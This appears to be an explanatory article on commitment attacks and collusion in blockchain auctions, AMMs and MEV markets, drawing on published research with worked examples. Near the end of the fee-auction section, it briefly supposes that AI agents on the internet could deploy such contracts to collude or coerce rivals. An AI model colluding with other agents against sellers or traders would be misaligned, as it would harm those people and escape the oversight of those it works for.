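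A low bidder can also lead by making a threat that would hurt itself. If the values are instead 4, 8 and 12, the ordinary auction earns the bidders 0, 4 and 8. The low bidder commits to bid just over 8 unless the others enter the lottery. Carrying out this threat would make it pay 8 for an item worth 4, but would also leave the middle bidder with nothing and the high bidder with only 4. The lottery offers them averages of 4 and 6, so both comply, and the low bidder gets an item for two cents. The high bidder averages 6 instead of 8, so the leader has extorted a fellow bidder as well as reducing the seller's revenue.

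The order of the contracts determines who can do this. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, a longer version of the auction paper, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) assume that the network orders the contracts randomly. They note that bidders can block the attack if enough of them commit to refusing before the attacker deploys its contract. After that, refusing only hurts them. Every bidder therefore has a reason to hurry, which can spoil the attack. If the middle and high bidders both deploy leader's contracts before seeing each other's, neither will have complied with the other's contract, so both will place their ordinary bids.

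Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study games in which nobody leads. Each player commits to a reaction function, a rule that gives its own action for every combination of the others' actions. An outcome can occur only if every player's action follows its rule, given the others' actions. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to copying each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by the best outcome that fits it, so the two players cooperate.

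With more than two players, these rules can support very many outcomes, so the theory predicts little. Gudmundsson and Hougaard narrow the range by considering only "safe" rules, which never leave a player with less than it could guarantee itself without them. The low bidder's threat to pay 8 for an item worth 4 is not safe, because the bidder would lose 4 by carrying it out and could guarantee itself zero by not bidding. Safe rules can still support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

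Gudmundsson and Hougaard also sketch how a contract could carry this out. Each player submits a rule and a deposit that caps its spending. A coordinating contract then finds an outcome that fits all the rules, makes the payments and returns the unused money. They have in mind joint investments and public goods, where such commitments help people who would otherwise free-ride on one another, but bidders could use the same design against a seller.

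### Ethereum's fee auction

Blockchain users compete for space in each block by offering fees. Bitcoin sells this space in a first-price auction, where each winner pays its own bid. Since 2021 Ethereum has used a mechanism called EIP-1559, which splits the fee into a base fee and an optional tip for the block producer. The network raises the base fee after crowded blocks, lowers it after blocks that are less than half full, and destroys the base fees it collects. When a block can't fit every transaction, the producer takes the ones with the highest tips, so the tips form a first-price auction.

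Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that their attack works on EIP-1559, ordinary first-price auctions, and auctions where the winners pay the highest losing bid. On Ethereum, however, bidders can save only the tips, because they still pay the base fee. The condition for joining the lottery therefore applies to each transaction's value minus the base fee.

Suppose three transactions worth 8, 10 and 12 compete for two places. A base fee of 5 reduces their values to 3, 5 and 7. The middle bidder earns 2 by refusing the high bidder's offer and an average of 2.5 by accepting it, so the attack works. With a base fee of 7, refusing still earns 2 but accepting earns an average of only 1.5, so the middle bidder refuses. In an ordinary auction, a seller who set a minimum price of 7 would defeat the same offer and keep the money that Ethereum destroys.

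The attack also needs a crowded block, because nobody has to outbid anyone if every transaction fits. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, find that EIP-1559 meets three common design goals when there is room for every transaction: users do best by bidding truthfully, block producers do best by following the rules, and no group of users can profit from a private deal with the producer. When transactions compete for space, EIP-1559 no longer meets the first goal, and they prove that no mechanism with truthful bidding can then meet all three.

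These goals concern private deals that include the block producer, whereas in Landis and Schwartzbach's attack the bidders combine against the producer. A mechanism that withstands one kind of collusion can therefore fail against the other. In *A Small Collusion is All You Need*, Gafni (2025) proved, under a mild assumption about ties, that if a producer and any number of users can profit from colluding, then a producer and at most two users can too. Small groups are easier to organise in the 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks. The lottery attack can't be reduced to a small group in this way, because everyone outside the reserved group has to agree to it.

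Landis and Schwartzbach consider adding a lottery to the fee mechanism, which would leave the bidders nothing to arrange. The mechanism would need the users' values to determine when a lottery was appropriate, and it is unclear how to get users to reveal them. Block producers would still lose their tips.

### Finding such contracts, and ruling them out

It is hard for a designer to calculate whether a game is safe from such contracts. The game tree that includes every contract one player might deploy is exponentially larger than the original, and each further contract enlarges it again. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that computing an equilibrium in these games is PSPACE-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and researchers don't expect a fast method to exist.

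Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method for solving games with two contracts in which players see all earlier moves. It works backward from the ends of the game tree and lists the outcomes that the leader can force. An outcome joins the list if the leader can threaten the follower with one the follower likes less. They conjecture that solving these games is already hard with three contracts.

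The hardness results mainly affect designers who want to prove that no attack exists. They do not protect sellers, because an attacker needs only one contract that works, and each bidder in the lottery attack only has to compare two payoffs.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if giving the players contracts, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They tested two escrow designs for online sales and found that only one was resilient.

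In the design that failed, the seller of a digital file first publishes a short fingerprint of it. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint and penalises whoever was wrong. The seller can commit to sending a worthless file unless the buyer commits to disputing a good one. Suppose the price is 100, the file is worth 150 to the buyer, and each side deposits 20. The buyer complies because it earns 30 even after losing its deposit, and would earn nothing by refusing.

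The seller gains nothing from this, since it receives 100 either way. The result depends on indifferent players preferring to harm others. A deposit above 50 would defeat this threat, although Landis and Schwartzbach report that a variant works against the full design with any deposit.

The design that passed is Schwartzbach's own, in which an oracle settles disputes. The oracle sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who forced the buyer into a false dispute might lose it, and therefore has no reason to make the threat.

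Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that a game that is safe when a given number of players have contracts is also safe when fewer do. The reverse does not hold. In one of their examples, no player gains from being the only one with a contract, but with two contracts one player can force another into a worse outcome. A third player can prevent this by committing first to a response that would make the threat useless. If the third player commits last, the protection fails, because everyone knows it will then do whatever suits it best.

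### Threatening Ethereum's voters

Commitments can also distort how Ethereum's validators agree on blocks. Validators deposit ether and earn rewards for proposing blocks and voting on them. Every 12 seconds, one validator proposes a block and a committee of others votes for the latest block they consider valid. This vote earns a committee member about a quarter of its total voting reward, but only if the vote turns out to be correct and the next proposer includes it in the next block.

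The next proposer controls the voters' pay. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the proposer could use this power to remove the current block and take its profitable transactions. Before the vote, the proposer announces that it will include only votes for the previous block. In a committee of 100 members, the network temporarily gives a new proposal extra weight equal to 40 votes, so the proposer's replacement block wins if fewer than 40 members vote for the current block.

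A voter earns the usual reward only if they comply and the attack succeeds, and nothing otherwise. Complying is never worse than refusing, so there is an equilibrium in which everyone complies. But there are also equilibria in which the attack fails, because complying earns nothing once enough voters refuse.

An attacker who will propose another block later can strengthen the threat by saying it will exclude today's refusers from that block too. Each voter has a 1 in 32 chance of being on the later committee, so complying now earns a little more even if today's attack fails. This makes complying the better choice whatever the others do.

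The threat has a weakness because proposers earn money for each correct vote they include, so an attacker who cares about profit would want to include the refusers' votes too. Sarenche and colleagues suggest a contract that destroys a deposit if the attacker includes those votes. The deposit must exceed the most that the attacker could earn by including them. Validators can reuse their existing deposits for this through services known as restaking protocols, which avoids the cost of raising new money.

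Voters who coordinate are harder to coerce. A staking pool, which runs many validators for its customers, could defeat the basic attack by itself if it controlled more than 40 per cent of each committee. The largest pool held 27.8 per cent in October 2024. Sarenche and colleagues say a longer version of the attack, which replaces several blocks in a row, is not a practical threat if enough voters coordinate. They describe another attack that gives even large pools a reason to comply, but the attacker must control at least half of the proposals over some short period.

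Sarenche and colleagues estimate that replacing one block would have earned an attacker about 170 euros in October 2024, 56 per cent more than an ordinary block. They propose letting the next committee, instead of the next proposer, certify which votes arrived on time. An attacker would then have to control about half a committee to withhold rewards. They estimate that the change would make blocks about 14 per cent larger.

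The voters gain less here than the bidders do in the auction. A complying voter earns only the reward it would have received for honest voting, while the attacker keeps the profit. The attack harms the proposer of the lost block and the users who relied on that block.

### Has anyone done this?

None of these papers reports a real case. Sarenche and colleagues calculated what an attack could earn. They note that more than 90 per cent of Ethereum's validators already run extra software to buy blocks from specialist builders, and that someone could extend this software to carry an attacker's instructions. Landis and Schwartzbach, who apply similar threats to exchanges in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), call their attack "not feasible to deploy today", partly because most blockchains offer contracts too limited a set of instructions. In 2025, Gafni still treated it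 as an open question whether users could arrange any collusion within 12 seconds.

A bidder in the fee auction also has to get its contract onto the blockchain beforehand. Landis and Schwartzbach acknowledge that this can cost as much as buying a place in the next block. They suggest using one contract for many blocks to spread the cost, or deploying it on a cheaper blockchain. But a contract on another blockchain would need an oracle to report the bids made on Ethereum, and deposits to punish anyone who bid too much. They also suggest that bidders could back their threats with reputation or staked money.

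In the closest cases observed, participants seem to have cooperated without such contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach cite work by Alfred Lehar and Christine Parlour, who found that Bitcoin miners left blocks partly empty while transactions were waiting, which suggests that the miners were keeping fees high. Arbitrage bots on Ethereum have also bid cooperatively at times.

Landis and Schwartzbach mention AI once in the auction paper, where they write that understanding these attacks may help predict the behaviour of "advanced intelligent systems that have access to the internet", since such systems could also use a blockchain. They did not test any AI system. Software agents could read and answer one another's contracts within 12 seconds more easily than people could, but they would still have to estimate the other bidders' values and agree on which of them leads.

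## Automated market makers and binding threats

Many of the transactions competing for block space are trades with an automated market maker (AMM), a smart contract that trades two assets from a pool at a price set by a formula. Liquidity providers deposit the assets and earn trading fees. In 2024, two papers applied the previous section's commitment attacks to AMMs. In one, liquidity providers threaten the people who set the AMM's fees. In the other, a block producer threatens its rivals so that it can overcharge a trader.

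### A pool of ether and dollars

The most common formula, which the exchange Uniswap made popular, keeps the product of the two reserves constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether (ETH) and 200,000 dollars, so the product is 20,000,000 and the starting price is 2,000 dollars per ETH. A trader who buys 1 ETH leaves 99 in the pool. The pool must then hold 20,000,000/99, or about 202,020 dollars, so the trader pays about 2,020. The next ETH costs about 2,061. Buying 10 ETH at once from the original pool would cost about 22,222 dollars, an average of 2,222 each.

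Many pools also charge a fee of 0.3 per cent on whatever the trader pays in, which brings the price of the first ETH to about 2,026 dollars. In general, if the pool holds X dollars and Y ether and charges a fee f, a trader who pays x dollars receives

Y(1 − f)x / (X + (1 − f)x) ether.

The pool is itself a commitment. As *FLAIR* (2023) notes, AMMs always accept small trades in either direction at the quoted price. Providers can withdraw their money, but while it is in the pool they cannot refuse a trade or raise the price in response to good news. If ether rises to 2,200 dollars elsewhere, an arbitrageur can buy 4.65 ETH from the pool for 9,762 dollars and resell it for 10,238. Before fees, the providers have sold for 476 dollars less than the market price.

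Some newer designs loosen the commitment. Uniswap Labs' *Introducing Permissioned Pools on Uniswap v4* (2026) announced pools that trade only with approved accounts. In "proprietary" AMMs, a single operator supplies the money and can change the price at any moment. Solmaz, Heimbach and Milionis (2026), in *Active Liquidity On Chain*, compared proprietary AMMs with ordinary pools on the blockchain Base, using the market price two seconds after each trade. By that measure, ordinary pools lost $0.62 per $10,000 traded, while proprietary ones gained $1.19. Because operators can change the price so freely, traders sometimes get a worse price than the one quoted.

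An ordinary pool's commitment is unconditional, so it does not make anyone collude. The pool offers every trader the same formula and neither rewards traders for holding back nor punishes them for competing. Its liquidity providers have a reason to compete with each other, even though they all sell at one price and share the fees, as a cartel might. The fees are divided in proportion to deposits, so each provider can take a larger share by depositing more.

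Ma and Crapis (2024), in *The Cost of Permissionless Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers*, model competition between liquidity providers. In their model, some traders trade a fixed amount regardless of the pool's size. If these traders pay 1,000 dollars in fees, ten competing providers keep 100 dollars of profit between them. The other 900 dollars covers arbitrage losses and the returns their money could have earned elsewhere. If the providers agreed to deposit very little, they could keep nearly all of the 1,000 dollars, but price-sensitive traders would get worse prices from the smaller pool. Such an agreement would be collusion, though outsiders could undermine it by depositing their own money. Belokon and Berezovskiy (2026), in *A game-theoretic analysis of the market microstructure in decentralized exchanges*, also find that each provider's share of the fees shrinks as others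 join.

### Sandwiching a trade

The price may move while a trade is waiting to enter a block, so traders set a slippage tolerance, the largest shortfall they will accept. A bot that sees the waiting trade can exploit the tolerance by buying just before the trade and selling just after it, which is known as a sandwich attack.

*Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives an example that fits our pool if we change the units. A trader offers 20,000 dollars, expects 9.066 ETH and will accept up to 1 per cent less.

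| Step | Dollars in the pool | ETH in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 100 |
| The bot buys 0.524 ETH for 1,057 dollars | 201,057 | 99.476 |
| The trader buys 8.975 ETH for 20,000 dollars | 221,057 | 90.500 |
| The bot sells 0.524 ETH for 1,269 dollars | 219,788 | 91.025 |

The trader gets exactly 1 per cent less than expected, and the bot gains 212 dollars. The missing 0.091 ETH was worth 181 dollars at the starting price. The bot gains more than that because it sells at the high price created by the trader's purchase, an opportunity that an arbitrageur would otherwise have taken.

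A tolerance of 0.1 per cent would cut the bot's gain to about 21 dollars, before two transaction fees. A 200-dollar purchase is not worth attacking, because it moves the price by only 0.2 per cent and the bot pays the pool's 0.3 per cent fee twice. Heimbach and Wattenhofer conclude that most traders could avoid sandwiches by fitting the tolerance to the trade instead of accepting the fixed figure that exchanges suggested. But if the tolerance is too small, the trade fails whenever the price moves slightly.

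Sandwich attacks are common. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) counted 30,607 on Ethereum and 28 million on Solana between July 2023 and June 2026, even among transactions that were supposed to be protected from them.

To do this, a bot needs its transactions in the right places in a block, but it needs no commitment device. A block producer may help in return for a share of the profit. The two then cooperate at the trader's expense, but the deal can be over within one block, so neither has to rely on the other's promises about the future.

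### The Grim Forker

Uniswap's providers originally kept the whole trading fee. Holders of the exchange's governance token, UNI, can vote to take part of it as a "protocol fee". Hajjar (2024), in *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, considers how providers could resist. Anyone can copy the exchange's code and launch a "fork" without the protocol fee, but a fork is of little use until others join it.

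In Hajjar's model, some traders use only the larger exchange, because splitting a trade costs a second transaction fee. Hajjar guesses that they make up a fifth of traders. The rest divide their trades in proportion to each exchange's deposits. A provider who moves alone to a small fork loses the business of traders who use only the larger exchange, and earns only 80 per cent of the original income. If governance takes a sixth of the fees, a provider who stays keeps 83 per cent, so the provider stays. A provider earns more by moving alone only if governance takes a larger share of the fees than the share of traders who use only the larger exchange.

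Hajjar's conclusion that the leading exchange is an "indisputable natural monopoly" rests on a calculation error. The calculation uses 99.7 per cent where the formula requires the trading fee, 0.3 per cent. With the correct figure, the 0.06 per cent protocol fee in Hajjar's example takes exactly a fifth of the providers' income, the point at which they become indifferent.

The Grim Forker contract makes the providers move together. They deposit their money in the contract, which places it in the exchange's pool, and at first they can withdraw it at any time. In each block, the contract checks whether the protocol fee is above a set threshold and whether the contract holds more than half of the pool's reserves. If both are true, it launches a fork without the fee, moves all its money there and locks it there for a set period.

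Governance wants to maximise its income from the protocol fee over time. Suppose traders exchange 10 million dollars per round and the threshold is 0.05 per cent. If governance charges the threshold fee, it earns 5,000 dollars every round. If it charges 0.1 per cent and the contract moves 60 per cent of the reserves, the fork becomes the larger exchange. The old exchange keeps 32 per cent of the trading (80 per cent of 40 per cent), and governance earns 3,200 dollars. The remaining providers then follow the traders, and governance's income falls towards zero.

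Governance could instead take almost the entire 0.3 per cent and earn about 9,600 dollars before everyone left. That would be worthwhile only if it valued a dollar in the next round at less than about 48 cents today. Hajjar accepts that governance dominated by short-term investors might let the fork happen. The model lets every provider switch exchanges in each round. Providers who react more slowly would give governance longer to collect, which would weaken the threat.

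The threat is credible once the contract holds more than half of the reserves, because the code then carries it out without anyone's approval. Providers lose no earnings by joining, since money in the contract earns the same as money placed directly in the pool until a fork happens. Hajjar shows that joining is rational for providers who expect governance to give in and have no conflicting interest, such as holding governance tokens.

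In the model, carrying out the threat would not hurt the providers, because they would earn the full fee on the fork once the traders followed them. The contract therefore mainly coordinates a move that would benefit all of them, whereas the threats in the auction could hurt the bidder who made them. Hajjar expects a real fork to be costly because traders might not trust an unfamiliar exchange. That would explain why providers might settle for a threshold above zero, but the paper leaves open how they would agree on one.

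If the threat works, the providers gain what the token holders lose, and traders still pay 0.3 per cent. Hajjar describes the providers as colluding, but this is closer to collective bargaining, since they are negotiating with governance, which can set the fee as it likes. It would be collusion if the providers used the same contract to force traders to pay a higher fee. Hajjar adds that if AI agents are to take part in these exchanges, designers will need fee rules that can withstand such commitments.

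### What happened when Uniswap introduced the fee

Uniswap had not yet activated its protocol fee when Hajjar wrote. In November 2025, Adams, Ng and Walsh, acting for the company and the foundation behind the exchange, proposed turning it on. Token holders approved the proposal in December by 125.3 million votes to 742. In the older pools, providers' fees fell from 0.30 to 0.25 per cent of each trade. In many newer pools, the protocol took a quarter or a sixth of the fees.

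Wang (2026), in *Causal Effects of Protocol-Fee Changes on Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers*, compared 779 of the affected pools with 303 similar pools that had no protocol fee, over the eight weeks before and after the change. Wang detected no large withdrawal, but the estimate for the amount of liquidity is consistent with anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of 39 per cent. The estimate for the number of providers is much more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 10 per cent.

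Supporters of the fee later proposed extending it to Uniswap's newest version. In a forum discussion, *[Temp Check] Activate v4 Protocol Fees*, they reported that the 25 largest affected pools on Ethereum still held 98.5 per cent of their earlier liquidity after seven months. An opponent warned that the extension "risks killing the LP [liquidity provider] base". The extension went ahead, and The Defiant's *Uniswap Protocol Revenue Nearly Triples After v4 Fee Switch* put the revenue at about 325,000 dollars a day. This money goes towards destroying UNI tokens, which benefits the remaining holders.

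The providers complained, but there is no sign that they bound themselves to leave. Most of them stayed, which fits Hajjar's explanation of why a provider does not move alone. This supports the model only loosely and does not test the contract. If governance takes a quarter of the fees, Hajjar's guess about traders implies that a rival fork could win up to a fifth of the trading.

### One buyer and several vendors

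In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach study a threat that block producers could use against traders. They compare the producers to vendors selling ice lollies along a boardwalk, and a trader to a buyer who wants one lolly and passes the vendors in order. The lolly represents the execution of one trade, and its price represents whatever the producer extracts from that trade, for example by sandwiching it.

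Suppose the trade is worth 100 dollars to the buyer if it happens in the next block, and loses a tenth of its value with each block of delay. The vendors set their prices at the same time, and the buyer then chooses among them. Sandwiching is wasteful because the vendor must pay fees and use block space. Suppose these costs consume a fifth of what the vendor charges.

Without contracts, competition protects the buyer. The second vendor would charge nothing, leaving the buyer with 90 dollars after the delay, so the first vendor can charge at most 10 dollars, of which it keeps 8. If the buyer lost nothing by waiting, the first vendor would also have to charge zero.

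Now the vendors can deploy contracts in the order in which the buyer meets them, and the buyer can commit last. The first vendor's contract has three rules:

- If any other vendor commits to a price below 100, the first vendor's price is zero.
- If all the others commit to 100 and the buyer commits to buying from the first vendor and paying it 100 directly, its price is also zero.
- Otherwise, its price is 100.

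A vendor that undercuts makes no sale, because the buyer can get the trade for free from the first vendor. The other vendors therefore lose nothing by committing to a price of 100 dollars. The buyer then faces that price everywhere and loses nothing by paying it. The first vendor earns 100 dollars instead of 8, partly because a direct payment avoids the waste of a sandwich attack.

The threat would not be believable without the contract. If the second vendor charged 50, waiting would leave the buyer with 45, so the first vendor could charge up to 55 and still make the sale. The first vendor would therefore have no reason to give the trade away.

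Landis and Schwartzbach's main theorem is that this game is not Stackelberg resilient, so contracts can change its equilibrium payoffs. This holds whenever there are at least two vendors, the buyer loses something by waiting, and sandwiching doesn't consume everything the vendor charges. The theorem does not show that the new equilibrium is unique. The other vendors and the buyer get nothing whether they comply or refuse, so any of them might refuse.

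The first vendor can give the other vendors a reason to comply by sharing a little of the money. It could ask the buyer for 99 dollars and pay each of them one dollar. But Ethereum chooses its block producers up to 64 blocks ahead, so paying 63 others would use up most of the proceeds. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest making a single payment to one of them, chosen at random, which still makes complying better than refusing on average.

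The trader bears the whole cost, and the first block producer takes nearly all the gain. If the other producers receive the small payments, the scheme is ordinary collusion, since they all profit by suppressing the competition that protected the trader. It is closer to coercion without the payments, because the other producers then go along only to avoid a fight they could not win.

Nobody has observed such a scheme. The buyer in the model has no alternative, whereas a real trader could use another exchange or decide not to trade, which would limit the price. The outcome also depends on who commits first. If a trader could commit before the producers did, by submitting a trade with a low slippage tolerance and no way to raise it later, the producers would have to choose between a small profit and none.

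## Arbitrage bots on Ethereum

The attacks in the previous two sections are theoretical, but arbitrage bots have been bidding against each other on Ethereum since 2017. These programs buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. The same few bots often compete repeatedly, which makes tacit collusion possible. For several years, anyone could see their bids.

Arbitrage bots' profits are a form of maximal extractable value (MEV), which is profit from choosing, inserting or ordering the transactions in a block. Profits from sandwich trades are another form. A searcher is the operator of a bot that looks for MEV.

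### Priority gas auctions

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied bots that buy and sell in a single transaction. Suppose one trader offers a token for 2 ether and another will pay 3 for it. The bot sends an order to its own smart contract, which makes both trades or, if either fails, cancels both. The bot therefore never ends up with a token it cannot sell.

Only the first bot to make the trades earns the 1 ether. Miners, who then produced Ethereum's blocks, generally gave priority to transactions offering a higher price per unit of computation (called gas). A bot could replace its waiting transaction with the same one at a higher price, and could see its rivals' offers as they spread through the network. The bots therefore kept outbidding each other until a miner produced the next block, which took about 15 seconds on average but could happen at any moment.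 Daian and colleagues named this a priority gas auction.

The most common Ethereum software relayed a bot's new bid only if it was at least 12.5 per cent higher than that bot's previous bid, though it could exceed the rival's bid by any amount. Losing also cost money, because miners usually included the losing transaction too. That transaction failed, but its sender still paid for the computation it used.

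The blockchain records only the bids that enter a block, so Daian and colleagues had to record the others as they travelled across the network. They ran a modified version of a standard Ethereum program on six computers in different places for nine months. The computers logged about 708 million observations of suspected arbitrage transactions, counting each copy that a neighbouring computer passed on.

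In one auction, on 15 November 2018, two bots competed to fill an order for an obscure token called Free Coin. Somebody had offered ten times the market price, probably because of a typing error, and filling the order would bring in about 0.79 ether, or 267 dollars. The bots opened at about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas and placed 85 bids in just under 14 seconds. The next block contained a bid of 134.02 gwei from one bot and 133.76 from the other, both placed about five seconds into the auction. The winner paid about 5 dollars in fees, or 2 per cent of its revenue, while the loser paid about 1.50 dollars and earned nothing.

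Both bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, presumably because news of the block had not reached them. The last bid, 8,856 gwei, would have cost about 1 ether, more than the trade was worth. It may still have made sense, because winning at that price would have meant a net loss of about 0.21 ether, while losing with the bot's previous bid would have cost it about 0.26.

Over time the bots settled on small raises, with a typical bot's median raise in an auction converging on either 12.5 per cent, the minimum, or 15 per cent. Across 138,948 arbitrage trades, the median profit was 65 per cent of revenue, but most of these opportunities had only one bidder, and the figure leaves out the cost of failed attempts. In contested auctions many winners earned almost nothing, although winners on average still kept more than half of the revenue.

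### Taking turns under threat

Miners earn less when bots bid low. If two bots could each bid only once, without seeing the other's bid, each would offer nearly the full value of the trade and keep almost nothing. Open bidding, where bots can see and respond to each other's bids, gives them a chance to keep more of that value.

In Daian and colleagues' model, two bots take turns bidding at set times, and each raises its own last bid by the minimum. Whichever is ahead when the block arrives wins, so both have a chance of winning cheaply. If one bids early or raises by too much, the other immediately bids slightly more than the trade is worth, which eliminates the profit. This strategy of cooperating until a rival deviates, then punishing as hard as possible, is called a grim trigger.

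Daian and colleagues proved that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium for two bots under conditions like those they measured on Ethereum. The result depends on how quickly a bot detects cheating. Their measurements suggested turns 0.4 seconds apart and a delay of 0.1 seconds before a bot sees its rival's bid. Suppose a bot has only one profitable turn left. If it jumps ahead now, it leads for 0.1 seconds before the other bot retaliates, and the chance that a block arrives in that time is about 0.7 per cent. It does better to wait for its turn, when it leads for 0.4 seconds and the chance is about 2.6 per cent.

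If the turns were 2 seconds apart and the delay were 3 seconds, jumping ahead would give the bot a chance of about 18 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for waiting. The bot would therefore jump ahead, so its rival would foresee this and jump first, and cooperation would unravel from the last turn back to the first.

No contract enforces this cooperation. The bots use smart contracts to trade, but they do not post deposits that they would lose by outbidding each other. The only penalty is a higher bid from the rival, and that threat may not be credible, because a Nash equilibrium does not require the punishment to be worth carrying out. A bot that punishes its rival and wins pays more than the trade is worth, when it could have outbid the rival slightly and kept some chance of a profit. A contract that forced the bot to punish would make the threat credible, but Daian and colleagues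 report no such contract.

### Were the bots cooperating?

Daian and colleagues say the bots were moving towards cooperation, but do not claim that it was perfect. They point out that perfectly cooperating bots would have had no need to bid against each other on the network. The bots could have agreed privately on who would take each opportunity, and that bot would have sent a single cheap bid. The many uncontested trades are consistent with such agreements, but also with rivals noticing the opportunity too late, and the public data are not enough to tell which happened.

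The small raises are weak evidence of cooperation. A competitive bot that answers each bid with the lowest one that beats it will also often raise by 12.5 per cent, because the software rejects smaller raises. Daian and colleagues describe such a strategy themselves. The random ending could also partly explain the high profits. The winner of the Free Coin auction paid little because the block included bids from when the price had reached only 2 per cent of the trade's value.

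Other measurements suggest competition. The bots became faster over the period and raised their bids more often in each auction, which tends to drive up the price. Cooperating bots would have an incentive to bid as slowly and rarely as possible.

Daian and colleagues also looked for deals between bots and miners, which could have let the bots bypass the auction. In preliminary checks they found none, since the bots' transactions were spread evenly across the mining pools.

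### Sealed bids and block builders

Daian and colleagues expected sealed bids to become the norm on blockchains without miners, where bots often know the next block producer in advance and can contact it privately. Ethereum began moving to sealed bids while it still had miners. In 2021 an organisation called Flashbots opened a private channel through which searchers could send trades and bids to miners without showing them to rivals.

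In September 2022 Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, and most validators now get their blocks from specialist builders. Searchers send their trades and sealed bids to the builders. Each builder assembles a block and offers to pay the validator to use it. The validator normally accepts the highest offer before seeing the block's contents, so in practice the builder chooses and orders the transactions.

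*Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (Chi, He and colleagues, 2024) identified 9.3 million arbitrages and sandwich attacks up to August 2023. Searchers sent 37.1 per cent of them through the public network in the Flashbots period, and 4.7 per cent after September 2022. The table gives the median profit as a share of revenue.

| Period | Public trades | Private trades |
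|---|---|---|
| Flashbots channel, from 2021 to September 2022 | 47.1% | 6.7% |
| Specialist builders, from September 2022 to August 2023 | 66.6% | 1.9% |

Searchers pay out almost everything they earn on private trades, as theory predicts for sealed bids. But competition may not be the only reason. A failed private trade costs nothing, so searchers can pursue opportunities too small to risk in public. Chi and colleagues estimate that 68 per cent of the private arbitrages they tested would have lost money on average if sent publicly.

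Sealed bids also make a grim trigger harder to use, because a searcher that cannot see its rival's bid cannot retaliate before the block is complete. Long-running collusion remains possible, since the searcher can see afterwards who won, and can then bid more aggressively next time. But the rival that cheated keeps its profit from that trade and may return under a new address.

### Searchers and builders that look connected

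Chi and colleagues then looked for searchers and builders that might be working together. They examined 54,273 trades that searchers made just after somebody else's private transaction to profit from the price change it caused, a practice known as back-running. They flagged a searcher and a builder as collusive if more than half of the MEV activity in the builder's blocks came from that searcher and more than half of the searcher's activity went through that builder.

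Three pairs met both conditions. Their median profit margins were 80.6, 46.1 and 44.7 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for private MEV trades in general. Chi and colleagues conclude that these searchers faced little competition, most likely because of collusion. The three pairs made 1,112 of the trades, about 2 per cent, and took in about 206 ether.

The margins support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. In one pair, the builder and the searcher's contract both use the name Boba, which suggests they have the same owner. If so, the searcher's payment to the builder only moves money within one business, and the reported margin shows little more than how that business keeps its accounts. Like the company that secretly owned both clouds, the business would need neither a deposit nor a promise from a partner.

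High margins can also come from skill. Suppose the best searcher can earn $100 from an opportunity because it has found a better route through the exchanges, while the next best can earn only $60. If the best searcher knows this, it can win by bidding just over $60 and keep almost $40.

Private order flow, meaning transactions that users send to only one builder or a few, can produce even higher margins. If only one searcher sees an opportunity worth 100 dollars, it can bid 1 dollar and keep 99. This may have happened in all three pairs, since their trades followed private transactions that the builder could see before the public did. The searcher would have needed access to the builder's information, which the builder could have granted through common ownership or an ordinary business contract.

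These arrangements may hurt others even if they involve only one company. A validator might have received a higher payment if other searchers had been able to bid. The trader whose transaction created the opportunity gets the same price, because the bot trades afterwards, but might have received part of the profit through a service that shares it. Chi and colleagues found that a typical user received 24 per cent of the revenue through one such service, MEV-Share, and 37 per cent through another, MEV Blocker. They found no statement on the Boba builder's website that it back-ran private transactions.

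It is difficult to tell from the blockchain who is cooperating with whom. Chi and colleagues' method missed about 92,000 arbitrages that an earlier team had found, because the profit went to an address other than the one that made the trade. The two addresses could belong to partners or to one person.

### Why a few firms dominate

The market has since remained concentrated. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) reports that one builder, Titan, built about half of Ethereum's blocks in May 2026. It also cites a study of arbitrage between blockchain exchanges and conventional ones, in which eleven searchers accounted for more than 80 per cent of the volume and two for almost half.

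Collusion is easier to organise among so few firms, but the market can become this concentrated without it. In Sarenche and Liu's model, searchers differ in how many opportunities they find and how well they exploit them. The highest bidder takes everything, so a searcher that is always slightly better than its rivals wins every time. Builders can get ahead by receiving private order flow or by joining with a searcher. Searchers then prefer the largest builders, which reinforces those builders' lead.

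Sarenche and Liu propose dividing the reward among several searchers according to what each contributes. This would give smaller searchers a reason to stay in the market, but it could also encourage a new form of collusion. A searcher could submit copies of its own trade under false names to collect several shares, and a validator could help in return for a cut. Their design limits this by capping the number of submissions that can share the reward and destroying part of it when there are more.

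### Turn-taking on Polkadot

Evidence of bidders cooperating is stronger on Polkadot, a network that links several blockchains. Until 2024, Polkadot auctioned the slots through which other blockchains could join, and the winners paid by locking up some of Polkadot's currency. It used candle auctions, which end at a random time (Häfner and Stewart, 2021, *Theoretical Analysis of Parachain Auctions*). Originally, bidding in these auctions stopped when a candle went out.

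Gafni cites work by Jonas Gehrlein, Samuel Häfner and Jörg Oechssler, who found signs that bidders in these auctions took turns. A bidder avoided competing for a slot that another wanted, and the other did the same in return, so both paid less. This arrangement can work without a contract, because a bidder that breaks it can expect competition when its own turn comes. The bidders were blockchain projects competing in auctions that lasted for days, so the finding is weak evidence of what autonomous bots would do in a few seconds.

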